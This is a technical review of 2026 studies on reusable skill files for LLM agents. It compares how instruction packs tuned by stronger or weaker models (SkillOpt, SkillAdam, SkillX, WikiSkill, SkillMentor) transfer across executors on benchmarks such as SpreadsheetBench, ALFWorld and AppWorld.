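| Found by search, then adapted to the task | 65.5 | 56.2 | 49.1 |

The adapted packs raised all three models above their baselines, by 4.4 to 9.6 points. But the agent had already attempted each task once, so some of the gain could come from the extra work. A fair control would give an agent without packs a practice attempt too.

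A strong model preparing a library for weaker ones would have to improve the packs before knowing the task. The researchers tried this with Claude and Qwen, and it made much less difference. With the right packs in the collection, Claude's score on SkillsBench rose by 1.9 points and Qwen's fell by 0.5. Each model improved its own packs, so nobody knows whether Qwen would have done better with packs improved by Claude.

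### Shortening the packs

Long packs seem to help less. On SkillsBench, tasks with packs of standard length gained 21.5 points, while tasks with the most comprehensive packs gained almost nothing. But the packs belong to different tasks, and the tasks with the longest packs may be harder. Separating the effect of length from that of difficulty would require testing packs of different lengths on the same task.

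*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested altered versions of the instruction packs on 40 of the SkillsBench tasks. For one version, a program kept some of each pack's original sentences and dropped the rest. For others, a model extracted the instructions, and a script arranged them as plain text or under headings with labels such as priority. In another, the agent received only selected parts of the pack. The model that did the rewriting saw neither the task nor any results.

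| Pack | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | – |
| Original | 42.5 | 64.2 |
| Shortened by a program | 44.2 | – |
| Plain text, rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 37.5 | – |
| Structured, rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 29.2 | 55.8 |
| Structured, rewritten by GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5 | 50.0 |
| Selected parts only | 34.2 | – |

The original packs raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 15.8 points, but the structured packs that GPT-5.5 wrote raised it by only 2.5, perhaps because the rewriting dropped details that the agent needed. The 13.3-point difference has a 95% interval of 4.2 to 22.5, but it is no longer statistically significant after Xu and Wu correct for making eight comparisons, so the evidence for this loss is only suggestive.

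Rewriting the packs didn't clearly hurt GPT-5.4 mini more than GPT-5.5. Both models lost between 11 and 12 points on average. GPT-5.4 mini lost more than GPT-5.5 with the packs that GPT-5.5 rewrote (13.3 points against 8.4), but less with the packs that GPT-5.4 mini rewrote (10.0 against 14.2).

Having the stronger model rewrite the packs made no reliable difference either. GPT-5.4 mini scored 3.3 points lower with GPT-5.5's versions than with its own, while GPT-5.5 scored 5.8 points higher with its own versions than with the smaller model's. Both differences could be due to chance. This is one of the few tests in which two models each used packs written by both, but the models only restated packs that people had already prepared. The quality of a pack written from scratch could depend much more on which model writes it.

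Choosing a stronger executor had a larger effect. With the same original packs, GPT-5.5 scored 21.7 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini but cost about 6.5 times as much per task ($0.041 versus $0.006). Per successful run, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.063 and GPT-5.4 mini about $0.015. The smaller model is therefore cheaper where a program can detect its failures and somebody can deal with them, but it fails more than half the time. Shortening the packs didn't save money, because a pack is a small part of the text the model processes and providers charge less for text that repeats between calls.

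## Skills developed on a large model and reused unchanged on a smaller one

SkillsBench shows how much a good skill pack can help, but people supplied its packs. In *SKILLOPT*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a strong model revise a skill file repeatedly and kept only the changes that raised a test score. They then gave some of the finished files, unchanged, to smaller models. Later studies have tried the same with other methods and newer models.

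### How SkillOpt improves a file

SkillOpt uses two models. The target model attempts training tasks with the current version of the skill file, and the optimizer model reads the resulting trajectories and proposes edits to the file.

In each round, the target attempts 40 tasks. The optimizer reads the trajectories in groups of eight, failures separately from successes, and looks for recurring mistakes. It proposes passages to add, delete or replace, merges overlapping proposals, and keeps at most four. This limit gradually falls to two.

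The target then attempts a separate set of validation tasks with the edited file, which replaces the old one only if it scores strictly higher. For the rest of that pass through the training tasks, the optimizer receives the failed edits so that it doesn't propose them again. Starting with the second of the four passes, it also compares the target's results on 20 tasks using the old file and the new one, then writes longer-term advice, which must pass the same validation test.

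When GPT-5.5 filled both roles, the final files for six benchmarks each contained only one to four accepted edits and were 379 to 1,995 tokens long. Producing each file took 21 million to 214 million tokens.

The file for SpreadsheetBench, where the agent edits workbooks, began with general advice to use Python's spreadsheet libraries. The accepted edits added instructions to inspect the whole workbook, fill the complete target range, and reopen the saved file to check it. They also added an instruction to write computed values even when the task mentions formulas, because the grader reads the cell values. The file for OfficeQA, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, includes an instruction to give the rounded value without any label. Rules like these cover the test's marking conventions as well as the work, so part of a large gain may come from fixing the form of answers that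 were already right.

### Files tuned for the small model

With SkillOpt files tuned for it, GPT-5.4-mini averages 64.3% on the six benchmarks, while the larger GPT-5.4 averages 59.7% without them. The tuning used GPT-5.4-mini's own runs and kept edits based on its validation scores. Microsoft Research's June 2026 blog post *SkillOpt* presents the result as a small model approaching the next tier. GPT-5.5 seems to have written the edits, since Yang and colleagues name it as the optimizer for two of the benchmarks, and the scores they give for those two match their main results.

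| Benchmark | Mini, no skill | Mini, file tuned on mini | Gain (points) | GPT-5.4, no skill | GPT-5.4, file tuned on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 75.9 | 80.2 | 4.3 | 76.9 | 83.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 36.1 | 47.5 | 11.4 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeQA | 22.1 | 48.8 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 62.8 |
| DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) | 71.4 | 90.9 | 19.5 | 77.6 | 91.2 |
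| LiveMathematicianBench (multiple choice) | 14.7 | 32.8 | 18.1 | 36.8 | 44.0 |
| ALFWorld | 73.1 | 85.8 | 12.7 | 75.4 | 91.0 |
| Average | 48.9 | 64.3 | 15.4 | 59.7 | 72.4 |

GPT-5.4-mini with its files beats GPT-5.4 without files on four of the six benchmarks. When both models have files, GPT-5.4 leads by 8.1 points on average, compared with 10.8 when neither has them.

This is good evidence that a file can help a small model a lot when a strong model edits it in response to the small model's mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini also gained when it edited its own files, though less. Neither result shows that a file developed on a large model would help a small model as much.

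### Files tuned on GPT-5.4

Yang and colleagues tested this on two of the six benchmarks. They tuned a file on GPT-5.4 and gave it unchanged to GPT-5.4-mini and the even smaller GPT-5.4-nano.

| Benchmark | Executor | No skill | File tuned on GPT-5.4 | Gain (points) | File tuned on the executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 45.5 | 9.4 | 47.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5 | 26.5 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
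| LiveMathematicianBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 19.2 | 4.5 | 32.8 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 28.8 | 5.6 | 27.2 |

All four scores rose, but only mini's 9.4-point gain on spreadsheets is clearly more than chance. The SpreadsheetBench test seems to have 280 tasks, because most of the scores correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 280. With that many tasks, mini's gain is a little over two standard errors, and nano's 3.0-point gain is less than one. The maths test has only about 120 questions, judging by the size of the training set, so neither gain there exceeds one standard error.

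On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4's file gave mini 82% of the gain it got from a file tuned on mini. For nano, the equivalent figure was only 16%. Nano can benefit from a file, since the one tuned on nano raised its score by 19 points. Either something in GPT-5.4's file didn't suit nano, or the file lacked advice that nano needed and GPT-5.4 didn't.

The largest transfer gain in the paper, 59.7 points, comes from moving a skill file for spreadsheet tasks from Codex to Claude Code. Both ran GPT-5.5, so the result isn't evidence about smaller models. Yang and colleagues also tested a skill file developed on one set of olympiad maths problems on another set. It added 3.7 points for GPT-5.4, 1.8 for mini and 1.3 for nano.

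Skill files tuned on a small model can also help a larger one. In *GraphSkillEvo* (2026), files tuned on GPT-5.4-nano raised GPT-5.4's score on all three benchmarks, whether SkillOpt or the paper's own method produced them. With the paper's method, GPT-5.4 scored 71.8% on SpreadsheetBench using the file tuned on nano and 69.4% using the one tuned on GPT-5.4 itself.

### SkillAdam's files on GPT-5.4-mini

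*SKILLADAM* (2026) tests transfer more broadly, on all six benchmarks. Its method resembles SkillOpt but keeps a list of known problems, the fixes tried and their results. If an edit helps on some tasks and hurts on others, the next edit has to be smaller. SkillAdam decides whether to accept an edit by rerunning the tasks that prompted it, without a separate validation set. The final test tasks are still new.

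The researchers tuned files on GPT-5.5 with both methods, then gave them word for word to GPT-5.4-mini:

| Benchmark | No skill | SkillOpt's file | Gain (points) | SkillAdam's file | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 75.9 | 80.8 | 4.9 | 78.9 | 3.0 |
| DocVQA | 71.4 | 90.4 | 19.0 | 91.2 | 19.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 36.1 | 61.4 | 25.3 | 65.0 | 28.9 |
| ALFWorld | 73.1 | 66.4 | −6.7 | 82.8 | 9.7 |
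| LiveMathematicianBench | 14.7 | 28.2 | 13.5 | 33.1 | 18.4 |
| OfficeQA | 22.1 | 51.2 | 29.1 | 55.8 | 33.7 |
| Average | 48.9 | 63.1 | 14.2 | 67.8 | 18.9 |

These are large gains for files that nobody adapted to the smaller model. With SkillAdam's files, GPT-5.4-mini beats GPT-5.5 without files, which averages 58.8%. GPT-5.5 averages 81.7% with the same files. Its score without them may understate its ability: on OfficeQA, for example, it scored 33.1% without a file, well below the older GPT-5.4's 50.0%.

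More than half of SkillAdam's lead over SkillOpt comes from ALFWorld, where mini scored 6.7 points lower with SkillOpt's file than with no skill file. With 134 tasks, that drop is only about 1.2 standard errors. The no-skill scores also come from Yang and colleagues' paper, while the SkillAdam researchers ran ALFWorld in their own setup. GPT-5.5 with SkillOpt reached 87.3% in that setup, compared with 95.5% in the original study. If the SkillAdam setup is harder, the file may not have hurt mini at all.

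Excluding ALFWorld, mini averages 64.8% with SkillAdam's files and 62.4% with SkillOpt's. On GPT-5.5, the average scores with the two sets of files differ by less than one point. The researchers suggest that SkillAdam's list of past fixes leads to general procedures instead of wording that happens to suit GPT-5.5. They acknowledge that the experiment tests the whole method, so it can't show which part made the difference.

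With SkillOpt's files from GPT-5.5, mini averaged 63.1%, close to the 64.3% it averaged with the files Yang and colleagues had tuned on mini itself. On spreadsheets, the GPT-5.5 file did much better than mini's own (61.4% compared with 47.5%) and also beat the file from GPT-5.4 (45.5%). GPT-5.5 solves far more of the spreadsheet tasks than either smaller model, so its runs may have given the optimizer better procedures to write down. On ALFWorld, however, mini scored 19.4 points higher with its own file. These comparisons combine results from two research groups, so differences in their setups could account for some of the gaps.

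### Why the retention ratio doesn't measure gain

The SkillAdam researchers also report a retention ratio, which divides the smaller model's score with a file by the larger model's score with the same file:

Retention = target score / source score

The average is 81.3% for SkillAdam's files and 76.2% for SkillOpt's. The formula doesn't include the smaller model's score without the file, so these figures don't show how much of the file's benefit carries over to the smaller model. Even if the smaller model ignored the file, its percentage would still reflect what it could already do.

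SkillOpt's files show the effect. Retention is 76.1% on both SpreadsheetBench and ALFWorld, yet mini gained 25.3 points on the first and lost 6.7 on the second. Mini's ALFWorld score without any file would have given a retention of 83.7%.

The same calculation for SkillAdam's files shows how much of each ratio mini would have reached without help:

| Benchmark | Retention with the file | Retention if mini ignored the file | Gain (points) |
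|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 98.8% | 77.4% | 19.8 |
| ALFWorld | 92.4% | 81.6% | 9.7 |
| SearchQA | 90.2% | 86.7% | 3.0 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 80.1% | 44.5% | 28.9 |
| OfficeQA | 77.4% | 30.7% | 33.7 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 48.9% | 21.7% | 18.4 |
| Average | 81.3% | 57.1% | 18.9 |

The two largest gains have some of the lowest retention ratios, while SearchQA has a high ratio and almost no gain. A file can also have a higher ratio because the larger model gained less from it. On DocVQA, mini did better with SkillAdam's file than with SkillOpt's, but SkillOpt's file has the higher ratio because GPT-5.5 also did worse with it.

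Dividing mini's gain by GPT-5.5's gain would fit the name better. On SearchQA, mini gained 3.0 points from SkillAdam's file and GPT-5.5 gained 9.8, so only 31% of the benefit carried over.

### A library from GLM-4.6

SkillOpt and SkillAdam each produce one file per benchmark, whereas *SkillX* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses GLM-4.6, a strong open-weight model, to build a library of many small skills for agents that use software tools. It then gives the library to Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2, which are weaker than GLM-4.6 on most of the tests.

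The library has three levels of skills. Planning skills list the steps of a whole task, such as finding the artist Spotify recommends most often to a user. Functional skills cover one step that may need several tools, such as logging in with a stored password. Atomic skills are notes on a single tool, including its usual settings and common mistakes.

GLM-4.6 attempts each training task four times and extracts skills from the successful runs. It merges similar skills and removes any that refer to tools or settings that don't exist. To extend the library, it explores tools it has rarely used or often misused, invents new tasks from what it finds, and repeats the process.

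Before it can use any skills from the library, the executor receives plans for similar tasks and rewrites them as a draft plan for the new one. The system then searches for skills that match each step, and the executor selects the ones that apply.

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the library on three benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps with hundreds of functions, BFCL-v3 tests tool use over several turns of conversation, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service in three industries. The scores are averages over four runs, with the gain in brackets:

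| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B alone | Qwen3-32B with library | Kimi K2 alone | Kimi K2 with library | GLM-4.6 alone | GLM-4.6 with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3 | 53.7 | 63.7 (+10.0) | 65.2 | 66.8 (+1.7) | 76.7 | 79.5 (+2.8) |
| AppWorld | 27.7 | 35.1 (+7.4) | 46.9 | 56.4 (+9.5) | 60.3 | 64.9 (+4.6) |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 53.8 | 66.9 (+13.1) | 75.6 | 78.1 (+2.5) | 76.3 | 82.5 (+6.3) |
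| τ²-Bench, airline | 38.8 | 47.5 (+8.8) | 51.3 | 58.8 (+7.5) | 70.0 | 76.3 (+6.3) |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 36.3 | 43.8 (+7.5) | 78.1 | 82.5 (+4.4) | 70.6 | 71.9 (+1.3) |

Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three, gained the most, an average of 9.4 points, compared with 5.1 for Kimi K2 and 4.2 for GLM-4.6. It closed between 22% and 58% of its gap to GLM-4.6. Some of the tests are small. The airline scores are consistent with 20 tasks run four times each, which would make Qwen's 8.8-point gain there seven extra successes in 80 runs.

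The library also helped two models that were not clearly weaker than GLM-4.6. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 2.4 points on AppWorld and 2.8 on BFCL-v3, while GPT-4.1 gained 0.5 points on AppWorld and 10.3 on BFCL-v3.

The choice of library version probably inflates the results slightly. Wang, Yu and colleagues say they stopped refining the library when its score on the test tasks no longer improved, so the test influenced which version they kept. For GLM-4.6, the reported scores match the best of six versions on both BFCL-v3 and AppWorld, and a different version is best on each. The versions' scores differ by only 1.0 point on BFCL-v3 and 3.4 on AppWorld, too little to explain Qwen's gains.

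The weaker models didn't all do best with the complete library. On AppWorld, Qwen3-32B did best with the planning skills alone, because it tended to copy the more detailed skills instead of adapting them to the new task. Kimi K2 did best without the planning skills, and only GLM-4.6 benefited most from all three levels. A library may therefore need to be adjusted to the model that uses it, which Lan and colleagues attempt with instruction packs.

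The paper reports no scores for Qwen3-32B or Kimi K2 using SkillX libraries they built themselves, so it is unclear how much of the gain required GLM-4.6.

### Tests with newer models

*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) provides the clearest test of skills written by a model released in the second half of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, attempted the training tasks and wrote the skills. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, then received two finished skill files, one from SkillOpt and the other from Trace2Skill, which combines lessons from many trajectories.

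On 175 tasks that require following a procedure, Qwen scored about 53.9% without a skill. SkillOpt's file raised its score by 5.4 points and Trace2Skill's by 13.5, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. But Qwen scored 62.0% with a human-written seed file, compared with 59.3% with SkillOpt's file. It also did better with a SkillOpt file built from its own runs and edits, so having a much stronger model write the file doesn't guarantee a better one.

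On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, neither file made a clear difference. The gains were 0.6 and 0.8 points, with intervals that include zero. This test was a control, because a procedure can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

In *SKILL.PNG* (2026), GPT-6 Luna, a new model, edited a SkillOpt file using runs by the small model Qwen3.5-4B. Three other models then used the file unchanged. All three improved on SearchQA, by 1.9 to 5.9 points, but none improved significantly on any other benchmark. None of these studies used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, to write skills.

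*From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) tested two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with skills developed on the other model. These skills raised scores in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average, but each model scored higher on average with skills developed on itself.

*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) reports larger improvements. Claude Opus turned existing skills into "capsules" for recurring requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 used them unchanged. Their average rewards rose by 0.16 to 0.25, bringing them close to the 0.69 Opus scored with the same capsules, and they used 72% to 81% fewer tokens. The baseline here is the original skills, so the results measure what Opus's preparation added to them, whereas the other studies measure gains over having no skill. Capsules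 from the cheaper Claude Sonnet also helped, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reward from 0.437 to 0.553 at its low reasoning setting.

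## Does a stronger author write better skills?

To test whether a stronger author writes better skills, researchers have to give one executor skills written by several models. Comparing a strong model's skill with the executor's own isn't enough, because the executor's own skill also responds to the executor's mistakes. A third author helps separate these effects. Suppose a small model does better with a large model's skill than with its own, but just as well with one from an even smaller model. The large model's strength then probably doesn't explain the improvement. The test also needs several executors, because a skill that helps one agent can harm another, as Lan and colleagues point out.

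Many studies test several models that use skills but only one that writes them. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), six models used the same skill library, unchanged, which was built from GPT-4o's runs. With the library, the small model Qwen3.5-9B completed 98.5% of ALFWorld tasks, more than GPT-4o's 96.3%. The study had no library from another model for comparison.

### Skills built from a shared set of notes

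*WikiSkill*, from Google and Virginia Tech, had models build skills over eight rounds. In each round, an agent attempts all the training tasks with the current skills. A second agent reads up to five failed and three successful trajectories and updates a set of notes called the wiki. A third agent reads the notes and at least four trajectories, then creates one skill or edits an existing one. The change is kept only if it raises the score on a validation set. The notes are kept either way, so the third agent can avoid repeating a failed change.

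On ALFWorld, for example, Qwen-3.6-27B kept picking objects up and putting them back. The first skill, "goal-directed-action", didn't improve the validation score. The system accepted the next skill, which contained a specific rule against returning an object to the place it came from.

The paper doesn't name the model behind the second and third agents. It credits each skill to one source model, which suggests that the same model was used for all three agents. If so, changing the model that writes the skills also changes the model that produces the runs.

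### Three sources and five executors

Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.6-27B and Gemini-3.5-Flash each supplied skills to all five executors. The other two executors, Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, also built skills for themselves. In these names, "4B" means 4 billion parameters. During the test, the harness put the full skills in the prompt, so the executor didn't have to find them. SealQA is a set of factual questions that require a web search.

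Each score is an average over three separately built sets of skills. A dash means that the skill doesn't exist, or that it is the executor's own and so appears in the "own" column.

| Benchmark | Executor | No skill | Own skills | From Qwen 4B | From Qwen 27B | From Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMathematicianBench | Qwen 4B | 29.1 | 49.7 | – | 59.7 | 62.6 |
| | Qwen 9B | 28.2 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
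| | Qwen 27B | 33.9 | 61.9 | 62.6 | – | 65.1 |
| | Gemma 31B | 33.9 | 56.7 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 61.8 |
| | Gemini | 33.0 | 72.6 | 67.5 | 73.9 | – |
| SealQA | Qwen 4B | 32.5 | 39.4 | – | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| | Qwen 9B | 26.3 | 43.1 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 39.6 |
| | Qwen 27B | 27.5 | 41.6 | 41.6 | – | 51.0 |
| | Gemma 31B | 30.6 | 41.2 | 38.8 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| | Gemini | 29.4 | 44.7 | 40.0 | 43.5 | – |
| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen 4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | – | 33.0 | 23.0 |
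| | Qwen 9B | 24.3 | 33.6 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| | Qwen 27B | 40.8 | 81.7 | 40.6 | – | 76.0 |
| | Gemma 31B | 48.3 | 68.0 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| | Gemini | 50.5 | 76.6 | 18.1 | 63.4 | – |
| OfficeQA | Qwen 4B | 30.2 | 28.5 | – | 25.4 | 32.2 |
| | Qwen 9B | 35.9 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 39.9 | 40.5 |
| | Qwen 27B | 42.1 | 53.7 | 52.9 | – | 52.5 |
| | Gemma 31B | 43.3 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 44.2 | 43.4 |
| | Gemini | 48.6 | 60.7 | 48.5 | 47.7 | – |
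| ALFWorld | Qwen 4B | 24.4 | 53.7 | – | 57.0 | – |
| | Qwen 9B | 34.7 | 63.4 | 69.2 | 70.2 | – |
| | Qwen 27B | 52.8 | 77.6 | 72.1 | – | – |
| | Gemma 31B | 50.4 | 64.4 | 66.9 | 66.9 | – |
| | Gemini | 85.9 | – | 87.3 | 86.8 | – |

Qwen 9B on spreadsheets gives the clearest evidence for a stronger author. It scored 50.5% with the 27B model's skills, 33.6% with its own and 25.0% with the 4B model's. The 16.9-point lead over its own skills is about four standard errors by the simple formula. That formula doesn't account for variation between sets of skills, and neither do the paper's significance tests, which resample only the test tasks.

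The results look quite different on the other benchmarks. Qwen 9B, Gemma and Gemini didn't build the 4B or the 27B model's skills, so they allow a fair comparison between the two sets. The last column shows how many more points these three executors scored on average with the 27B model's skills than with the 4B model's.

| Benchmark | Qwen 4B, no skill | Qwen 27B, no skill | Advantage of the 27B model's skills |
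|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 14.6 | 40.8 | 35.2 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 29.1 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| SealQA | 32.5 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| OfficeQA | 30.2 | 42.1 | 0.3 |
| ALFWorld | 24.4 | 52.8 | 0.2 |

Almost all of the advantage comes from spreadsheets. The 27B model wasn't clearly better than the 4B model at maths or web search, so there was little reason to expect it to write better skills for them. It was much better at household tasks, but its skills for those were still no more useful to other models.

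In one of the paper's main examples, Qwen 9B scored 70.2% on ALFWorld with the 27B model's skills and 63.4% with its own. It scored 69.2% with the smaller 4B model's skills, so most of the improvement doesn't appear to depend on a stronger author.

### Why the strongest source didn't always win

The paper concludes that stronger models don't necessarily write better skills. Gemini has the highest average score without skills. But on the four benchmarks for which Gemini built skills, Qwen 4B, Qwen 9B and Gemma averaged 0.4, 2.0 and 4.0 points higher, respectively, with the 27B model's skills than with Gemini's.

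Gemini built no skills for ALFWorld because it passed all 18 validation tasks before the first round, and the process stops when there is nothing left to improve. A source can therefore be too good at a task to produce a skill for it, even when weaker executors still have a lot of room to improve, as they did on ALFWorld.

OfficeQA shows that a model may find a good procedure without being able to follow it. The 4B model's skills lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised the 27B model's from 42.1% to 52.9%, nearly as much as the 27B model's own skills did. OfficeQA also found that small models lost track of the search instructions in long documents and went back to their usual way of reading. The skills didn't help the 4B model, but its drop of about three tasks out of 172 is too small to conclude that they hurt it.

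Larger models also gained more from using the same skills. The 27B model's spreadsheet skills added 18.4 points for Qwen 4B, 26.2 for Qwen 9B and 40.9 for the 27B model itself. When each model uses only its own skills, this effect can't be separated from the quality of the writing. WikiSkill's average gains with self-written skills rose from 12.3 points for Qwen 4B to 23.9 for the 27B model, and better use of the skills could account for much of that increase.

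Skills from a weak model can sharply lower an agent's score. With the 4B model's spreadsheet skills, Gemini's score fell from 50.5% to 18.1% and Gemma's from 48.3% to 37.1%. The skills contained workarounds that kept the 4B model from making errors, such as writing Python commands on a single line, but these stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts. Long series of small checks also used up Gemini's limited steps before it finished the task.

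The method can matter more than which model writes the skills. Removing the notes but keeping Gemini lowered its average over the four benchmarks by 15 points, from 63.7% to 48.7%. Replacing Gemini's skills with the 27B model's lowered it by only 6.5 points.

### One small writer and eight sources

*SkillMentor* comes closer to changing only the source of the runs. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, always writes the skills. The researchers train it separately with each of eight executors, whose weights don't change.

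The mentor explores a simulated environment and invents eight practice tasks. The executor and a stronger reference model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both attempt them. The mentor picks the task where the executor scores furthest below the reference model, reads the failed run and writes eight candidate skills. The executor tries the task again with each one. The best skill enters the library only if it raises the executor's score on that task by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning rewards the mentor for finding tasks with large gaps between the two models and for writing skills that close those gaps.

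The researchers then gave each executor the libraries developed with the other seven models. The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed, with a row for each source and a column for each executor. Models are ordered from highest to lowest score without skills.

| Source of the runs | Qwen 9B | MiMo 7B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 2B | Gemma 7B | DeepSeek 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
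| No skills | 30.0 | 26.2 | 24.4 | 23.1 | 21.8 | 20.8 | 19.5 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 9B | **41.0** | 28.6 | 31.3 | 24.3 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MiMo 7B | 41.6 | **34.0** | 31.0 | 30.1 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 23.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 4B | 40.3 | 33.5 | **35.1** | 27.2 | 23.7 | 22.0 | 21.8 | 14.9 |
| Qwen 2B | 41.2 | 34.1 | 35.2 | **32.0** | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.7 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 41.1 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 32.2 | **25.0** | 27.6 | 20.8 | 22.5 |
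| DeepSeek 7B | 40.6 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 24.6 | **30.5** | 24.6 | 16.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.8 | 34.7 | 34.9 | 31.5 | 25.2 | 30.7 | **27.5** | 17.1 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 41.3 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 24.7 | 29.8 | 26.9 | **24.3** |

The bold scores are for skills developed with the executor itself. Above them, every executor is using skills from a stronger source, and it always does worse than with its own. Below them, the source is weaker, and the executor does about as well as with its own. The researchers ran the same grid on BFCL-v3, the test of tool use, and the pattern is the same. The average gains over no skill, in points, are:

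| Source compared with executor | Benchmark | Gain from own skills | Gain from the other model's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | AppWorld | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Stronger | BFCL-v3 | 17.4 | 9.0 |
| Weaker | AppWorld | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Weaker | BFCL-v3 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

Skills from a stronger source always beat no skill, but they gave only about half the gain.

### The blind-spot argument

The researchers attribute this to blind spots, their term for mistakes that an executor makes repeatedly and that a skill could prevent. A strong executor makes fewer of these mistakes in training, so its library lacks warnings that a weaker executor needs. A weak executor makes most of the strong one's mistakes as well as others, so its library includes warnings about all of these.

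The libraries fit this account. On AppWorld, training with Qwen 9B produced 29 skills, while training with Qwen 4B produced 42. The extra skills are mostly about how to call functions and fill in their arguments. In one task, Qwen 4B repeatedly tried to log in to a phone app with an email address instead of a phone number. The mentor would have no reason to write a warning about this mistake for a model that never made it.

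But the grid doesn't fully support this argument. If weaker sources always provided more of the necessary warnings, Qwen 0.6B should do better with skills from Qwen 2B than with skills from Qwen 9B. On AppWorld, it scored 16.6% with Qwen 2B's skills and 17.1% with Qwen 9B's. It did much better (22.5%) with skills from Gemma 7B, which is also stronger than Qwen 0.6B but belongs to a different family. Whether two models make similar mistakes may therefore matter as much as their strength.

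The selection rule gives self-developed skills another advantage, because each one has already helped that executor on at least one task. This can't be the whole explanation, since skills from weaker sources did just as well without that check.

The weak-to-strong results are also surprisingly uniform. All 56 scores are within one point of the executor's result with its own skills, and on AppWorld none differs by more than 0.7 points. The paper's main results list what appears to be a variation of about one point for such scores, so scores with libraries from separate training runs should differ more than these do. The pattern needs confirmation from another group.

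### Do the two studies conflict?

In *WikiSkill*, Qwen 4B scored 39.2% with the 27B model's skills and 34.7% with its own, averaged over the four benchmarks for which all three sources built skills. In *SkillMentor*, weaker models never did better with a stronger model's skills. Several differences between the two studies' designs could explain the different results.

When the mentor in *SkillMentor* writes a skill, it reads the executor's failed run but not a successful one. A strong executor fails less often, so its runs lead to fewer warnings, and its better solutions never reach the library. In *WikiSkill*, the agents also read successful runs, so they can copy a procedure that the weak model wouldn't have found.

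The two studies also differ in which model wrote the skills. In one, a 27B model seems to have written the skills drawn from the 27B model's runs, while in the other a 4B model wrote every skill.

The tasks also call for different kinds of help. On AppWorld, many failures come from a wrong argument or a missing login, and a short warning can prevent them. Editing a workbook requires a program that works from start to finish, so a weak model may need the whole method, which a list of its own past errors won't provide.

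Both studies tested Qwen3.5-9B with skills written by Qwen3.5-4B. In *SkillMentor*, the 9B model did about as well with these skills as with its own on both benchmarks. In *WikiSkill*, it did at least as well with them on maths and household tasks, about the same on OfficeQA, and slightly worse on web search. It did much worse only on spreadsheets, scoring 25.0% compared with 33.6% with its own skills. *WikiSkill* didn't test the 4B model with the 9B model's skills, so the reverse pairing can't be compared across the two studies.

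The results are therefore compatible. A strong source helps when the executor lacks a working method, and the executor's own runs help when it knows the method but keeps making small mistakes. This would also explain why GPT-5.5's SkillAdam files helped GPT-5.4-mini a lot. It would explain why GPT-5.4's SkillOpt file did so little for GPT-5.4-nano on spreadsheets, too, if nano had difficulties that GPT-5.4 never had. But no study has tested the explanation directly, for example by also giving the mentor the strong executor's successful runs.

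### Changing only the writer

*SkillMentor* also kept the executor fixed and changed the mentor. Three of the mentors worked from prompts alone, without special training. Qwen3.6-Flash has 35 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion.

| Executor | Benchmark | No skill | Qwen 4B as mentor | Qwen3.6-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen 4B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | AppWorld | 30.0 | 34.0 | 36.1 | 37.9 | 41.0 |
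| Qwen 9B | BFCL-v3 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 59.8 | 63.5 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 4B | AppWorld | 24.4 | 29.5 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen 4B | BFCL-v3 | 40.2 | 47.5 | 52.0 | 55.2 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | AppWorld | 20.8 | 25.5 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | BFCL-v3 | 35.5 | 42.0 | 46.2 | 49.5 | 52.3 |

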